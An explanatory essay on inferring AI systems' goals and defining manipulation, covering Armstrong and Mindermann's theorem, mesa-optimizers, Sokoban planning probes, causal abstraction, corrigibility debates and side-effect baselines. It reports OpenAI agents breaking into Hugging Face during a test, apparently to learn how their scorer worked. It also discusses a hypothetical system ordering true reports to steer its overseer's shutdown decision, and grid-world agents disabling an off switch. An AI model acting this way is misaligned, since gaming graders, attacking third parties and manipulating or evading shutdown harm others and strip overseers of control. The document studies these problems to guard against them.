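*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that no test of behaviour can rule out rival accounts of a system's target. The paper is about people, but its proofs apply to anything that acts. A system's *policy*, π, is what it would do in every possible state. A *reward function*, R, here gives a number to each action in each state. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the system's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if p(R) = π.

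Any reward function can be part of an explanation of a system's behaviour, because some planner will always turn it into the observed policy. Suppose the engineer's AI system regains access to a server whenever it loses access. Each row of the table fully explains this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Competent: does what is best for its goal | High when the system has access |
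| Reversed: does what is best for the opposite of its goal | High when the system is locked out |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the system does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the system does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

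Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, doesn't pick out the first row. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. A short program can apply any planner to its reward function and get the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Given the policy, a short program can also build any of the last three rows. For the greedy row, it only has to give a reward of 1 whenever an action matches the policy. Those three rows are therefore about as short as an explanation can be. The second row is about as short as the first, because reversing two signs turns one into the other.

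The word "about" matters because, under the usual way of favoring simple explanations, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits make it a million times less likely. This would count heavily against the second row if reversing the signs always took 20 bits, but the number of bits depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could invent a language in which the intended explanation is the shortest of all. They assume only that a reasonable language can express operations like negation briefly. A preference for the first row over the second would then come from the choice of language, which has nothing to do with the AI system. Penalizing slow programs doesn't help either, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy does.

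For people, Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the intended explanation is *more* complex than the empty ones, because it has to include the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This is less convincing for some machines, since the shortest program for a strong Go player's policy may well contain a search procedure and the rules for scoring a game. By choosing the simplest explanation, we would then find a program that contains the goal, but we still wouldn't know which part was the goal or whether the program was raising or lowering the score.

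The result also assumes that the observer already knows what the system would do in every state, so all five explanations make the same predictions about what it will do next. The engineer has seen only some of the system's behavior, and simplicity can still help her predict the rest. The choice of explanation matters more if somebody changes the system. Suppose a developer replaces the planner with a competent one and leaves the reward function alone. The system will keep regaining access if the first row was right, but it will start locking itself out if the second was right.

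Whether an agent's target can be read from its behaviour matters most to anyone who wants to help the agent reach it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour makes the loss at least half the largest possible in that environment.

### What experiments and assumptions recover

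An observer could work out a perfectly rational agent's reward function by watching it act under every possible rule for what its actions do. Only the function's zero and unit would remain unknown, and these don't affect the agent's choices. Kenton and colleagues' experiments with the mouse on ice relied on this kind of rationality. But if the agent has unknown biases, further experiments only reveal more of its policy, and the observer can still split the larger policy in the same five ways.

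The observer therefore needs an assumption about the planner. A common one is *noisy rationality*, which means that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If a woman picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, this assumption implies that she values tea 1 unit more, because e/(1 + e) is about 0.73. The assumption fails when people repeatedly make the same mistake. A smoker who wants to quit but lights up nine times out of ten appears to value the cigarette 2.2 units more than going without. If he kept smoking at that rate, watching him for another year would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

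Abel and colleagues list Occam's razor among the principles that can rule out meaningless goals and cite Armstrong and Mindermann's paper as an example. But that paper argues the razor isn't enough. Orseau and colleagues got sensible goals for their triangle because they also fixed the planner in advance.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they define what counts as roughly rational behavior and no observation can establish them. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that systems don't reliably do the opposite of what they are after, which is enough to reject the second row of the table. The target we attribute to a system still depends on the observer's assumptions, but that doesn't make all five rows equally plausible.

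All five rows describe the same behavior, so we can't distinguish between them by watching the system or by training it, since training rewards or penalizes what the system does. To test the assumption about the planner, we have to examine the system's internals.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold would beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, and either of two exactly opposite goals could explain why. She may want his money and be going by the cards, which make her the likely winner. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be going by his confidence, which suggests that he has the one hand that beats hers.

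If we could read the procedure Alice follows, we would know whether she is trying to win or to lose. If she is trying to win, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she is trying to lose, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. We could also show her Bob's cards and watch what she does, provided we assume that she doesn't act against her own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading the procedure works only if its parts mean what they seem to mean. Alice's brain has no labels like the "chance of winning" that a programmer might give a variable.

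### Optimization as internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most influential definition of an optimizer in terms of its internals. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. A bottle cap does not qualify because it runs no algorithm. Its designer was the optimizer, since she searched through possible tools for one that would keep water in a bottle.

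Training is also a search through possible settings of a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer*. If it produces a network that itself searches, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the objective for training but not the mesa-objective. Suppose they reward a system for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody will notice the difference until it enters a maze with blue doors and a red chair.

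"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that there is no unique behavioural objective without an assumption about the planner. If a system has a mesa-objective, that objective doesn't have this problem, because it is the function the system's search uses to score its options.

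Many systems that people worry about may not have an explicit internal objective. Humans are Hubinger and colleagues' main example of mesa-optimizers. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people often decide not to have children. Yet probably no part of the brain stores an explicit function that the rest of the brain works to maximize. If so, people aren't optimizers under a definition that requires such a function, although they steer the world more than any other animal does.

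A network can also pursue the wrong thing without searching. The agent that learned to collect keys and ignore chests could be a small network that moves towards the nearest key. Its developers would face the same problem if it compared thousands of routes to that key. This is one reason to agree with Shah, who finds inner objectives unnatural in Flint's framework and doesn't see that as a loss. Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

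Search matters more for how a system copes with new obstacles. If someone builds a wall across the usual route to the key, a network that compares routes can find a way around, while one that always moves towards the nearest key may push against the wall forever. So the definition is a poor guide to whether a system has the wrong target, but a better guide to how hard the system will be to stop.

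Ngo proposes defining optimization by the computation a system performs instead of the outcomes it brings about. Under this definition, a chess program that always loses to a perfect opponent can still be optimizing in those games, because it performs the same computation as when it beats everyone else. The proposal as stated is broader than definitions that require explicit search, so it could also cover a program that finds the minimum of a function by solving a formula. Anyone who adopts it still has to specify which computations count, and then find them inside networks that nobody programmed by hand.

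### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have found good evidence of one such computation, planning, in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned from 250 million moves. Its designers hadn't given it a model of the game to plan with. The agent did better with extra time before its first move. Planning could explain this, but so might clever rules of thumb.

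Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that planned would keep track of two things for each square: the direction, if any, from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction, if any, in which it would next push a box off it. They tested this with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to read such facts from a network's internal activity. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and used the activity for one square. The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes given only the board.

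Across the whole board, the probes' answers usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the agent first planned an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the plan they read from it predicted its later actions more and more accurately.

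The researchers also edited the plan to test whether it affected the agent's behaviour. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each type and compared the results with those of same-sized edits in random directions.

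| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random edit | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits along random directions varied widely in their results, but edits using the probes' patterns did better on average in every layer. After a successful edit, the agent took a different route but still put the boxes on their targets. The edits therefore changed how the agent pursued its goal but not the goal itself, as we would expect if the patterns encode a plan.

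Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the agent saved after every million moves of training, up to 50 million. The copies from which probes could read plans well also solved more levels when they had extra time.

Bush and colleagues' results are strong evidence of planning in one agent and one game, with some support from a different network and from a version of Pac-Man. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which the agent replaces a bad route with a better one. They also didn't identify an explicit function that scores the plans, so although the agent clearly does something like search, it may not fully meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Whether ordinary networks learn to plan in ordinary environments is still an open question, as Bush and colleagues say.

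### Could a rock be planning too?

Bush and colleagues had to decide which patterns of activity to count as a plan. One might object that with enough freedom in that choice, we could find a plan in anything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. If he was right, a rock implements the Sokoban agent's planning just as much as the agent does.

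Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a rock over seven minutes and a machine that alternates between states A and B. Signals from outside keep reaching the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can therefore let "A" stand for all the physical states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for those in the other three. Under this mapping, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the machine would. The same method works for any other sequence of states.

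Chalmers replied that the rock matches only what the machine did on one occasion. A system implements a machine only if it would also have moved to the right next state from any of the machine's other states, including ones that never came up. If someone had warmed the rock at 12:03, it might not have gone from A to B.

He then found that this requirement is easy to meet if the machine takes no input. A rock can meet it if one part runs through a fixed series of states, like a clock, and another part stays wherever someone sets it, like a dial. Machines with inputs are harder to imitate, but a system can still meet the requirement without doing the machine's computation. For example, one device might output zero whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If we give the first device a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts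 as implementing the second, although it does no arithmetic.

Chalmers's solution was to describe a machine's state as many separate parts and to require that each part correspond to a different region of the physical system. Each region must also respond correctly to every combination of the other regions' states. By this standard, very few physical systems will implement a complicated machine, and a rock will not.

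In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that over a limited time every open system implements the *trace* of a program, meaning the series of states the program goes through on one run. Whatever this implies about minds, an engineer can't learn from a trace what her AI system would do if she cut off a route it is using, because a trace records only one run. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* adds that by Putnam's method a list of whole numbers could implement any program, since we can pair step 1 with the number 1 and so on. Somebody has to run the program first to find out what the steps are.

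Even a strict standard can leave more than one mapping. Suppose the output of an electronic circuit has a high voltage only when both its inputs do. If a high voltage means "true", the circuit computes "and". If a *low* voltage means "true", it computes "or", because the output is low whenever at least one input is. Both readings correctly predict what the circuit would do with any input. Shagrir's *computation implementation cognition* examines whether theories of implementation can avoid cases like this, in which one system implements several machines at once. The two readings of the circuit differ by a reversal of signs, much like the first two rows of the table of planners. An engineer who connects the circuit to a motor doesn't need to choose between them, because she can use either to predict when the motor will run.

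### Any algorithm in any network

The problem of mappings has come back in research on neural networks. *Causal abstraction* is a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. For example, a language model should complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One algorithm for this first records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher replaces the part of its internal state that supposedly holds this record with the same part from a sentence in which the giver was named first. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi".

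To do this, she first needs a mapping that identifies which part of the internal state holds the record. Like Chalmers's standard, the method checks what the network would do if its state were different. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this check isn't enough. If researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, then any network that solves a task counts as implementing *any* algorithm for the same task.

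The proof's most important conditions are that each layer of the network preserves all the information about its input and can still lead to every possible output. A complicated mapping can then carry out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to pass the information along. Because the internal state still identifies the sentence exactly, the mapping can recover the sentence, compute what the algorithm would have recorded, and choose a replacement state that makes the network give the right answer.

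Experiments support this. Sutter and colleagues tested language models whose weights were still random, and a flexible enough mapping got a perfect score on the task with the names, even though the models had learned nothing and so could not have learned the algorithm. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to get the task right only after about 3,000 steps of training. The most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start, while the score of a linear mapping, which can do little more than rotate the internal state, rose roughly in line with the model's own ability.

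Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust only linear mappings but say they can't justify this formally. Their linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself did, so it may also have done some of the computation. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information in ways that a linear mapping would miss. The strictest mapping they tried gives each variable its own neurons, which is close to Chalmers's requirement of separate regions, and it generally scored worst. Researchers who allow only strict mappings may therefore miss algorithms that a network really uses, while allowing looser ones leads them to find algorithms that it doesn't use.

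Testing a mapping on new cases helps show whether it describes how the model works. Sutter and colleagues fitted a mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it scored poorly on sentences with other names. If it had captured how the model represents the giver, it should have worked for any name.

Bush and colleagues' evidence stands up well to this criticism. Their probes were linear and small, so they were unlikely to be solving Sokoban themselves. A probe given only the board did poorly, which suggests that the agent had already computed most of what the other probes read from it. The edits also worked on levels designed for them. Nobody has shown that a rock, or a network with random weights, would pass the same tests.

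"This network implements search" is true only relative to a mapping, but some mappings are much better than others. A researcher can favor mappings too simple to perform the search themselves, choose one before seeing the results, and check that it still works in new situations. An engineer who plans to monitor her AI system's internal state for plans to get around a password needs that last check, because a mapping that works only for the passwords she used to fit it won't reveal plans to get around a new one.

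### Answer keys or the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The harm was plain, but it was much harder to tell what the agents were after. They might have wanted the answer keys to the test or to understand the scorer, the software that graded them. METR investigated their behavior and reasoning and judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked.

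The two readings call for different remedies. If the agents were after the answers, OpenAI could remove the reason for the attack by using problems that have no stored answers or keeping the answers where agents can't reach them. That would do little good if they were after the scorer, because agents that don't know the grading method would still have a reason to find it out. OpenAI could then tell them how the grading works, though this may make the scorer easier to cheat. It would probably also have to change any training that rewards a high score however the agent gets it, since an agent trained that way may investigate whatever grades it next, including the people who review its work.

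Both readings could also be partly right. An agent may want both the answers and an understanding of the scorer in order to get a high score, just as the mouse moved across the ice to get the cheese. What the agents wrote about their reasons is good evidence only if those reasons guided their actions, and we can't assume they did, any more than we could trust a label in Alice's head.

In either case, OpenAI should block the route that the agents used. To find out what else to change, it could repeat the test in a sealed copy of the network with imitation companies to attack. One group of agents would get a full description of the scorer at the start. Another would get problems without stored answers and be told so. If attacks become rarer only in the first group, the agents were probably after the scorer. If attacks become rarer only in the second, the agents were probably after the answers.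 If attacks stay as common as before in both groups, neither remedy is likely to be enough.

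## Human goals, manipulation and the choice of a default

Experiments might show OpenAI what goals its agents had. A company that wants its agents to help people also has to know people's goals. Those are no easier to find out, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to people as much as to machines.

Many alignment proposals take human goals as given. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI systems whose only goal is to empower a particular person, the *principal*, to guide, correct and control them. Such a *corrigible* system would let her change its goals or shut it down, and wouldn't deceive or manipulate her. If she told it to maximize her company's profits, it would first ask over what period and by what methods.

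These questions help only if they bring out what the principal already wants, but a question can also create a new desire. A manager who has never thought about layoffs may start to care about them because the system asks whether to rule them out. A system that predicted this could steer the company just by choosing its questions.

### People as uncaused causes

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that nobody has a definition of manipulation that would reliably constrain a very capable AI system, and that such a definition may not exist. Byrnes studies how to build AI safely with motives loosely modeled on human ones. He would like a system both to want people to feel good and to respect their preferences and norms, but he worries that the first motive would gradually override the second. A system that wanted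 people to feel as much pleasure as possible could follow every social norm while gradually shifting the norms, until people approved of spending their lives on drugs. A ban on manipulation might prevent this, if someone could specify what counts as manipulation.

Byrnes's account of the ordinary concept starts with how people predict one another. Someone watching a woman drink coffee can't predict every movement of her hand, but can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth. Byrnes thinks we treat the unpredictability as part of her nature and explain the result by what she wants, as if the want had no cause. Learning what caused the want therefore weakens our sense that she is in charge. A man who learns that his empty stomach releases a hormone that makes him want food may feel that the hormone is partly controlling him.

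We use these supposedly uncaused wants to decide who is responsible. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back through Ahmed to Bob and say Bob manipulated him. If Ahmed knew what the button did, we trace the press only as far as Ahmed. Byrnes thinks our ideas of empowerment, corrigibility and responsibility all rely on tracing causes back to a person and stopping there.

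An observer who can predict the person very well has little reason to stop there. Suppose the engineer asks the AI system on her servers for a report, so that she can decide whether to leave it running overnight. The system can predict that she will switch it off if the report opens with last week's errors, and leave it on if the report opens with the work it has finished. Both reports would be true and contain the same facts. If she gets no report, she will leave it on out of habit. A system that couldn't predict her would write a report and leave the decision to her, but this one can foresee what she will decide whichever report it sends, and also if it sends none.

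Byrnes compares such a system to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who has no notion of letting the rocks decide for themselves. He considers the reply that a confused concept can be harmless. For example, NASA engineers calculate the moon's path correctly even though it seems to follow them when they walk at night. He finds this comparison worrying because the engineers succeed by ignoring the illusion and using physics. A capable AI system might likewise plan with an accurate model of people and never use the concept of manipulation. People who are good at influencing others aren't a reassuring example either, since they tend to describe what they do as inspiration or leadership.

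Some commenters on Byrnes's post thought that it relied too much on free will. One described deception without invoking free will. In this account, a system says something false or incomplete, a person predictably forms a wrong belief, and she acts on that belief in a way that serves the system's preferences instead of her own. Another pointed out that in control theory, a device controls for something if it pushes an error signal towards zero, which doesn't require anything uncaused. Byrnes replied that even if an ordinary concept is incoherent, a similar, well-defined concept can capture much of it. He had discussed free will partly to persuade readers that a precise concept of manipulation might not exist, but he didn't claim to have proved that it doesn't.

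The commenters are right that people still have goals even if their behavior can be predicted. Dennett's Martians could calculate the stockbroker's every movement, and she would still want to sell her shares. But this doesn't solve the engineer's problem, because the system can choose which of several decisions she will reach, and she has no settled preference for it to look up. To say that a report pushed her toward a decision, one must first say what she would have decided otherwise.

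### Two replacements for the ordinary concept

Demski's Vingean agency looks like a promising replacement, because it defines agency by what an observer can and can't predict and doesn't require wants to be uncaused. Byrnes accepts that someone might make it precise, much as physicists made temperature precise, but he thinks it would miss manipulation altogether. Suppose an AI system brainwashes a man into wanting as many paperclips as possible, and he then carries out a brilliant plan to make them. An observer can predict the paperclips but not the steps of the plan, so the man is still a Vingean agent. His goal came from the AI, but Vingean agency depends only on how he pursues it.

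Another possibility is to require an AI system to be indifferent to what people end up wanting. Flint's definition gives a way to check for this indifference. If the engineer leaves the system running after reading its reports, whatever she thought beforehand and whatever her colleague tells her, then she and the system together look like an optimizing system with that decision as its target. An indifferent system would give her relevant information without steering her towards any particular result.

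Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because he thinks the most important job of advanced AI is to discover new truths, particularly about how to make AI safe, and explain them to people. To explain something unintuitive, a teacher has to notice where the student is confused and keep trying until the student understands. The teacher is then optimizing what the student ends up believing, and those beliefs affect what the student wants. An AI system that didn't aim to be understood would produce explanations that nobody could use.

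One commenter suggested that the system should aim to help people fully understand the evidence and arguments, without steering them toward any particular conclusion. This seems to me the best suggestion. Teachers do something similar when they test whether students can state an argument even if they reject it. A developer could train a system on how well its users do on such a test, without scoring their final decisions.

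But somebody would still have to choose what goes into the test. A user who perfectly understands ten arguments for a plan and one against it will probably favor the plan, even if there are nine other good objections that nobody explained to her. The test also doesn't protect her from a system that is sincerely wrong. Another commenter pointed out that a person can patiently explain a conspiracy theory with the same good intentions as someone explaining a truth.

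### Wentworth's argument from the parts of a mind

In a comment on Byrnes's post, Wentworth gives a reason to expect that a good definition of manipulation exists. Hard problems break up into smaller ones, so a natural design for a general intelligence would have many copies of a problem-solving module, each passing parts of its problem to others. A module could often do better on its part by overwriting another module's goal so that both worked on the same thing. If modules did this all the time, the system would be bad at complicated problems. Wentworth concludes that a strong general intelligence must have some way of keeping its parts from manipulating one another. He guesses that different designs would arrive at much the same way, though he admits that his argument doesn't identify it.

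Byrnes doubts that human minds have such separate modules. Suppose he wants to look nice tonight and needs to dry a wet sweater in ten minutes. Very high heat would dry it in time but shrink it. He wouldn't use it, because the goal of looking nice stays in the back of his mind while he thinks about drying. He compares this to looking closely at one part of a large painting while remaining aware of the rest.

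Wentworth answered that deleting the goal wouldn't help to dry the sweater. The danger he sees is that someone working on the drying problem would stop paying attention to looking nice, and he thinks people constantly get so caught up in a task that they forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but added that people later notice they have missed their real goal and learn from it. The only lesson he sees for AI is that the system should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind, drop ideas that would bother her, and learn from its mistakes, which many people already treat as the obvious plan.

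Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his account may not help much with people. The parts of one mind serve a common goal, which determines which kinds of interference count as harmful. If the drying problem takes over and the sweater shrinks, the person fails by her own standard. An AI system and the engineer have no common standard unless somebody gives them one, and what the engineer wants is itself in question. Learning how a capable AI system keeps its own parts working toward one goal would be useful, but researchers would still have to decide what serves as the common goal between the system and its user.

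### If the AI had done nothing

A more direct method is to compare what a person wants after interacting with an AI system to what she would have wanted if the system had done nothing. Max Harms proposed this in 2024 as a stopgap. He couldn't define the difference between good and bad ways of changing someone's values, so he suggested penalizing both. He acknowledged that this would discourage a system even from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who would be glad to have her mind changed by it.

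Byrnes thought that Harms had understated the problem, because plain true information can also change what a person wants. In a comment, Harms agreed and said he worries about an AI system warping his values by telling him a series of facts. But he wants to protect only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The system could tell him that a store is closed, which would change his plan to go there. It shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He also gave the example of driving home and learning that an accident had closed the road. He took a detour, but he still judged outcomes in the same way.

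Byrnes then added a note saying that he might have overstated his objection. He still can't use the proposal, because he has no idea how to give the kind of AI he studies a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction. Harms agrees that the stopgap is bad and asked only why Byrnes thought it was worse than Harms did.

Harms's distinction deals well with the closed store, but the case of the pigs is harder. Suppose a woman cares about every animal that can suffer, but wrongly believes that pigs can't. An accurate article about pigs would correct her belief, and she would stop buying bacon. Another woman might stop buying it because a story changed her values. An AI system that saw only their shopping couldn't tell the two women apart, for the same reason that behavior alone can't separate a planner from its goal. To apply the penalty, the system needs an assumption about how a person's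 mind divides into beliefs and values, as well as a default.

We could also compare a person's conclusions with those she would reach by herself, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. A system would be counselling her if it moved her towards those conclusions and manipulating her if it moved her away from them. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he asks whether endless reflection has a well-defined result and whether the person might go mad before reaching it. He also doesn't know how to train a system to aim for that result.

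### Sushi, vases and three baselines

"If the AI had done nothing" can mean that it was never switched on, or only that it kept quiet for a moment. Researchers who want to stop AI systems from breaking things have tested how much this matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, trained simple agents in small grid worlds. At each step, an agent received:

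task reward − β × (how far the world is from the baseline)

The number β sets how much side effects matter. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase, since the detour takes little extra effort, but will still break eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

The distance from the baseline can be measured in several ways. *Relative reachability* scores how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The score is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if it needs more steps, and 0 if it can't get there at all. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline. *Attainable utility*, which Turner proposed with two colleagues in 2019, uses a set of reward functions instead of states, and averages how much the agent's best possible result on each has changed.

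Krakovna and colleagues combined these measures with three baselines. The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can get there just as quickly with or without taking the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, the agent learned to take the customer's food away under both measures. Once the customer eats the dish, the agent can never return to any state in which the dish exists, so it receives a penalty for something the customer did. The other two baselines prevent this *interference*, because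 the customer eats the sushi in the comparison world too.

In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, agents often took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. The vase breaks if the agent never acts, so under this baseline a rescued vase counts as a side effect until it breaks.

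Suppose, to simplify, that the agent loses 2 points for each step the vase is off the belt. Over a 20-step episode, an agent that leaves the vase off loses 40 of its 50 points, while one that puts it back after three steps loses only 6. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 2 points once, when it takes the vase off. From then on, the comparison world also contains a safe vase, so putting it back would only add another penalty.

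| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's sushi | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

The table shows the results for relative reachability when delays count. Offsetting disappears if the measure ignores delays and counts only lost possibilities. Taking the vase off then loses nothing, because the agent can always put it back.

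The stepwise baseline also needs a correction, because it misses delayed damage. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing breaks at that step, and by the time the vase breaks, skipping the latest action wouldn't save it. The agent would therefore never incur a penalty for the damage. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing two futures in which the agent does nothing from that step on, one starting from the actual world and the other from the comparison world. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent incurs the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

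The baseline also affects whether an agent lets people switch it off. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that might stop it before it reached its goal. With the starting-state baseline, it left the switch alone under every penalty tested. With the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but not when they counted every difference. Counting only losses didn't deter the agent because it loses nothing by staying on, compared with being switched off. But counting every difference also discourages changes that people want.

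Doing nothing can be a bad default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road. If the car does nothing for a moment, it crashes, so a penalty for doing more damage than that default would not count spilling a passenger's coffee. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but it works only for driving, and they wanted a rule that would work for any task.

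Relative reachability also depends on the state space. If a room has ten states, five with the vase intact and five with it broken, breaking the vase puts half of them out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. If the describer distinguishes ten flower arrangements for each state with an intact vase, there are 55 states, breaking the vase puts 50 of them out of reach, and the penalty rises to 0.91. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which people could supply through feedback. Those people, rather than the describer, would then decide how much the flowers matter.

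These experiments are good evidence about which incentives a baseline creates, but weaker evidence that the penalties would work elsewhere. The researchers chose β for each world by checking which value produced the behavior they wanted. Side-effect penalties are meant for situations in which a developer doesn't already know what good behavior looks like, so she couldn't choose β this way.

### Defaults for a change of mind

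The same three baselines give different results when we apply them to a person's values. With a starting-state baseline, an AI system would try to keep the engineer's values as they were on the day she installed it. If a friend or a good novel were about to change them, the system would have a reason to intervene, as the agent did with the sushi.

An inaction baseline lets friends and novels influence her, but it encourages offsetting. If the system had taught her some philosophy and she had come to care about something new, it could reduce its penalty by talking her out of that new concern. It would also have a reason not to protect her from a cult that she would have joined if the system had done nothing. Harms has acknowledged this problem of outside manipulation and suggested making the comparison over only a short time. That is much like the stepwise baseline, and it would let the system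 help her defend herself, because her values would hardly change if it stayed silent for a minute.

Comparing outcomes with the default over only a short period makes slow changes harder to catch. If the system is penalized in proportion to the size of each change, a thousand small nudges carry the same penalty as one large change of the same total size. But if a developer only limits how much the system may change a person's mind in one step, it can stay below the limit every time, and each day's default will include the effects of the day before. Byrnes fears that a society's norms might drift this way. Silence can also do harm, as doing nothing can on the winding road, because someone who has just asked whether a command is safe may take silence as a yes.

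Later proposals involve the same choices. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the *off-switch game*, a simple model of whether an AI lets a person switch it off. The design gives a system five objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. They are weighted so that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. The low-impact objective extends attainable utility preservation. This ordering could prevent a system from sacrificing people's access to the switch to finish a task faster. Truthfulness alone wouldn't stop it from choosing which true report to show the engineer first, and any penalty for impact needs a default to measure impact against.

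A mistake in the comparison can have extreme results. Harms once defined a principal's power as how well things go in one case minus how well they go in another, so that a powerless person would score zero. He later found that a system could raise this score by making the second case worse. He also found that the second case was the one in which people act on their own values, as they normally do, so the formula rewarded the system for ruining the actual world. He now advises discarding it.

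### What could justify a default

People who measure optimization can report a result for each baseline, as ARC Prize does for each harness. A developer who trains a system not to manipulate people can't do this, because the system has to send one report or another. Someone has to write a default baseline into its specification, or the training data will supply one that nobody has examined. The observer's choice of baseline then affects what the system does as well as how it is described.

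No experiment can show which default is correct, but developers can rule some out by the behavior they lead to. Even people who disagree about what a side effect is would nearly all agree that a robot shouldn't take a customer's dinner or smash a vase it has just rescued. A developer could collect similar cases about influence, such as a user who asks for help leaving a cult, and reject any default that gives the wrong result.

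The person whose mind might change has a special claim to choose. Byrnes notes that she has to judge the change beforehand, because a successfully brainwashed person is happy to have been brainwashed. A commenter suggested calling a change *legitimate* if she would trust the opinions it leads to. People usually trust their future opinions more than their present ones because they expect to learn things, but not when they expect to be drunk or deceived. Many people refuse heroin for this reason, although they know they would want more after taking it.

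Consent in advance isn't a complete safeguard. Another commenter pointed out that some people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated. If a system gradually changes what people approve of, their advance approval will protect them less over time. Writing the standard down early and having people who don't use the system review any changes to it would make this drift easier to notice.

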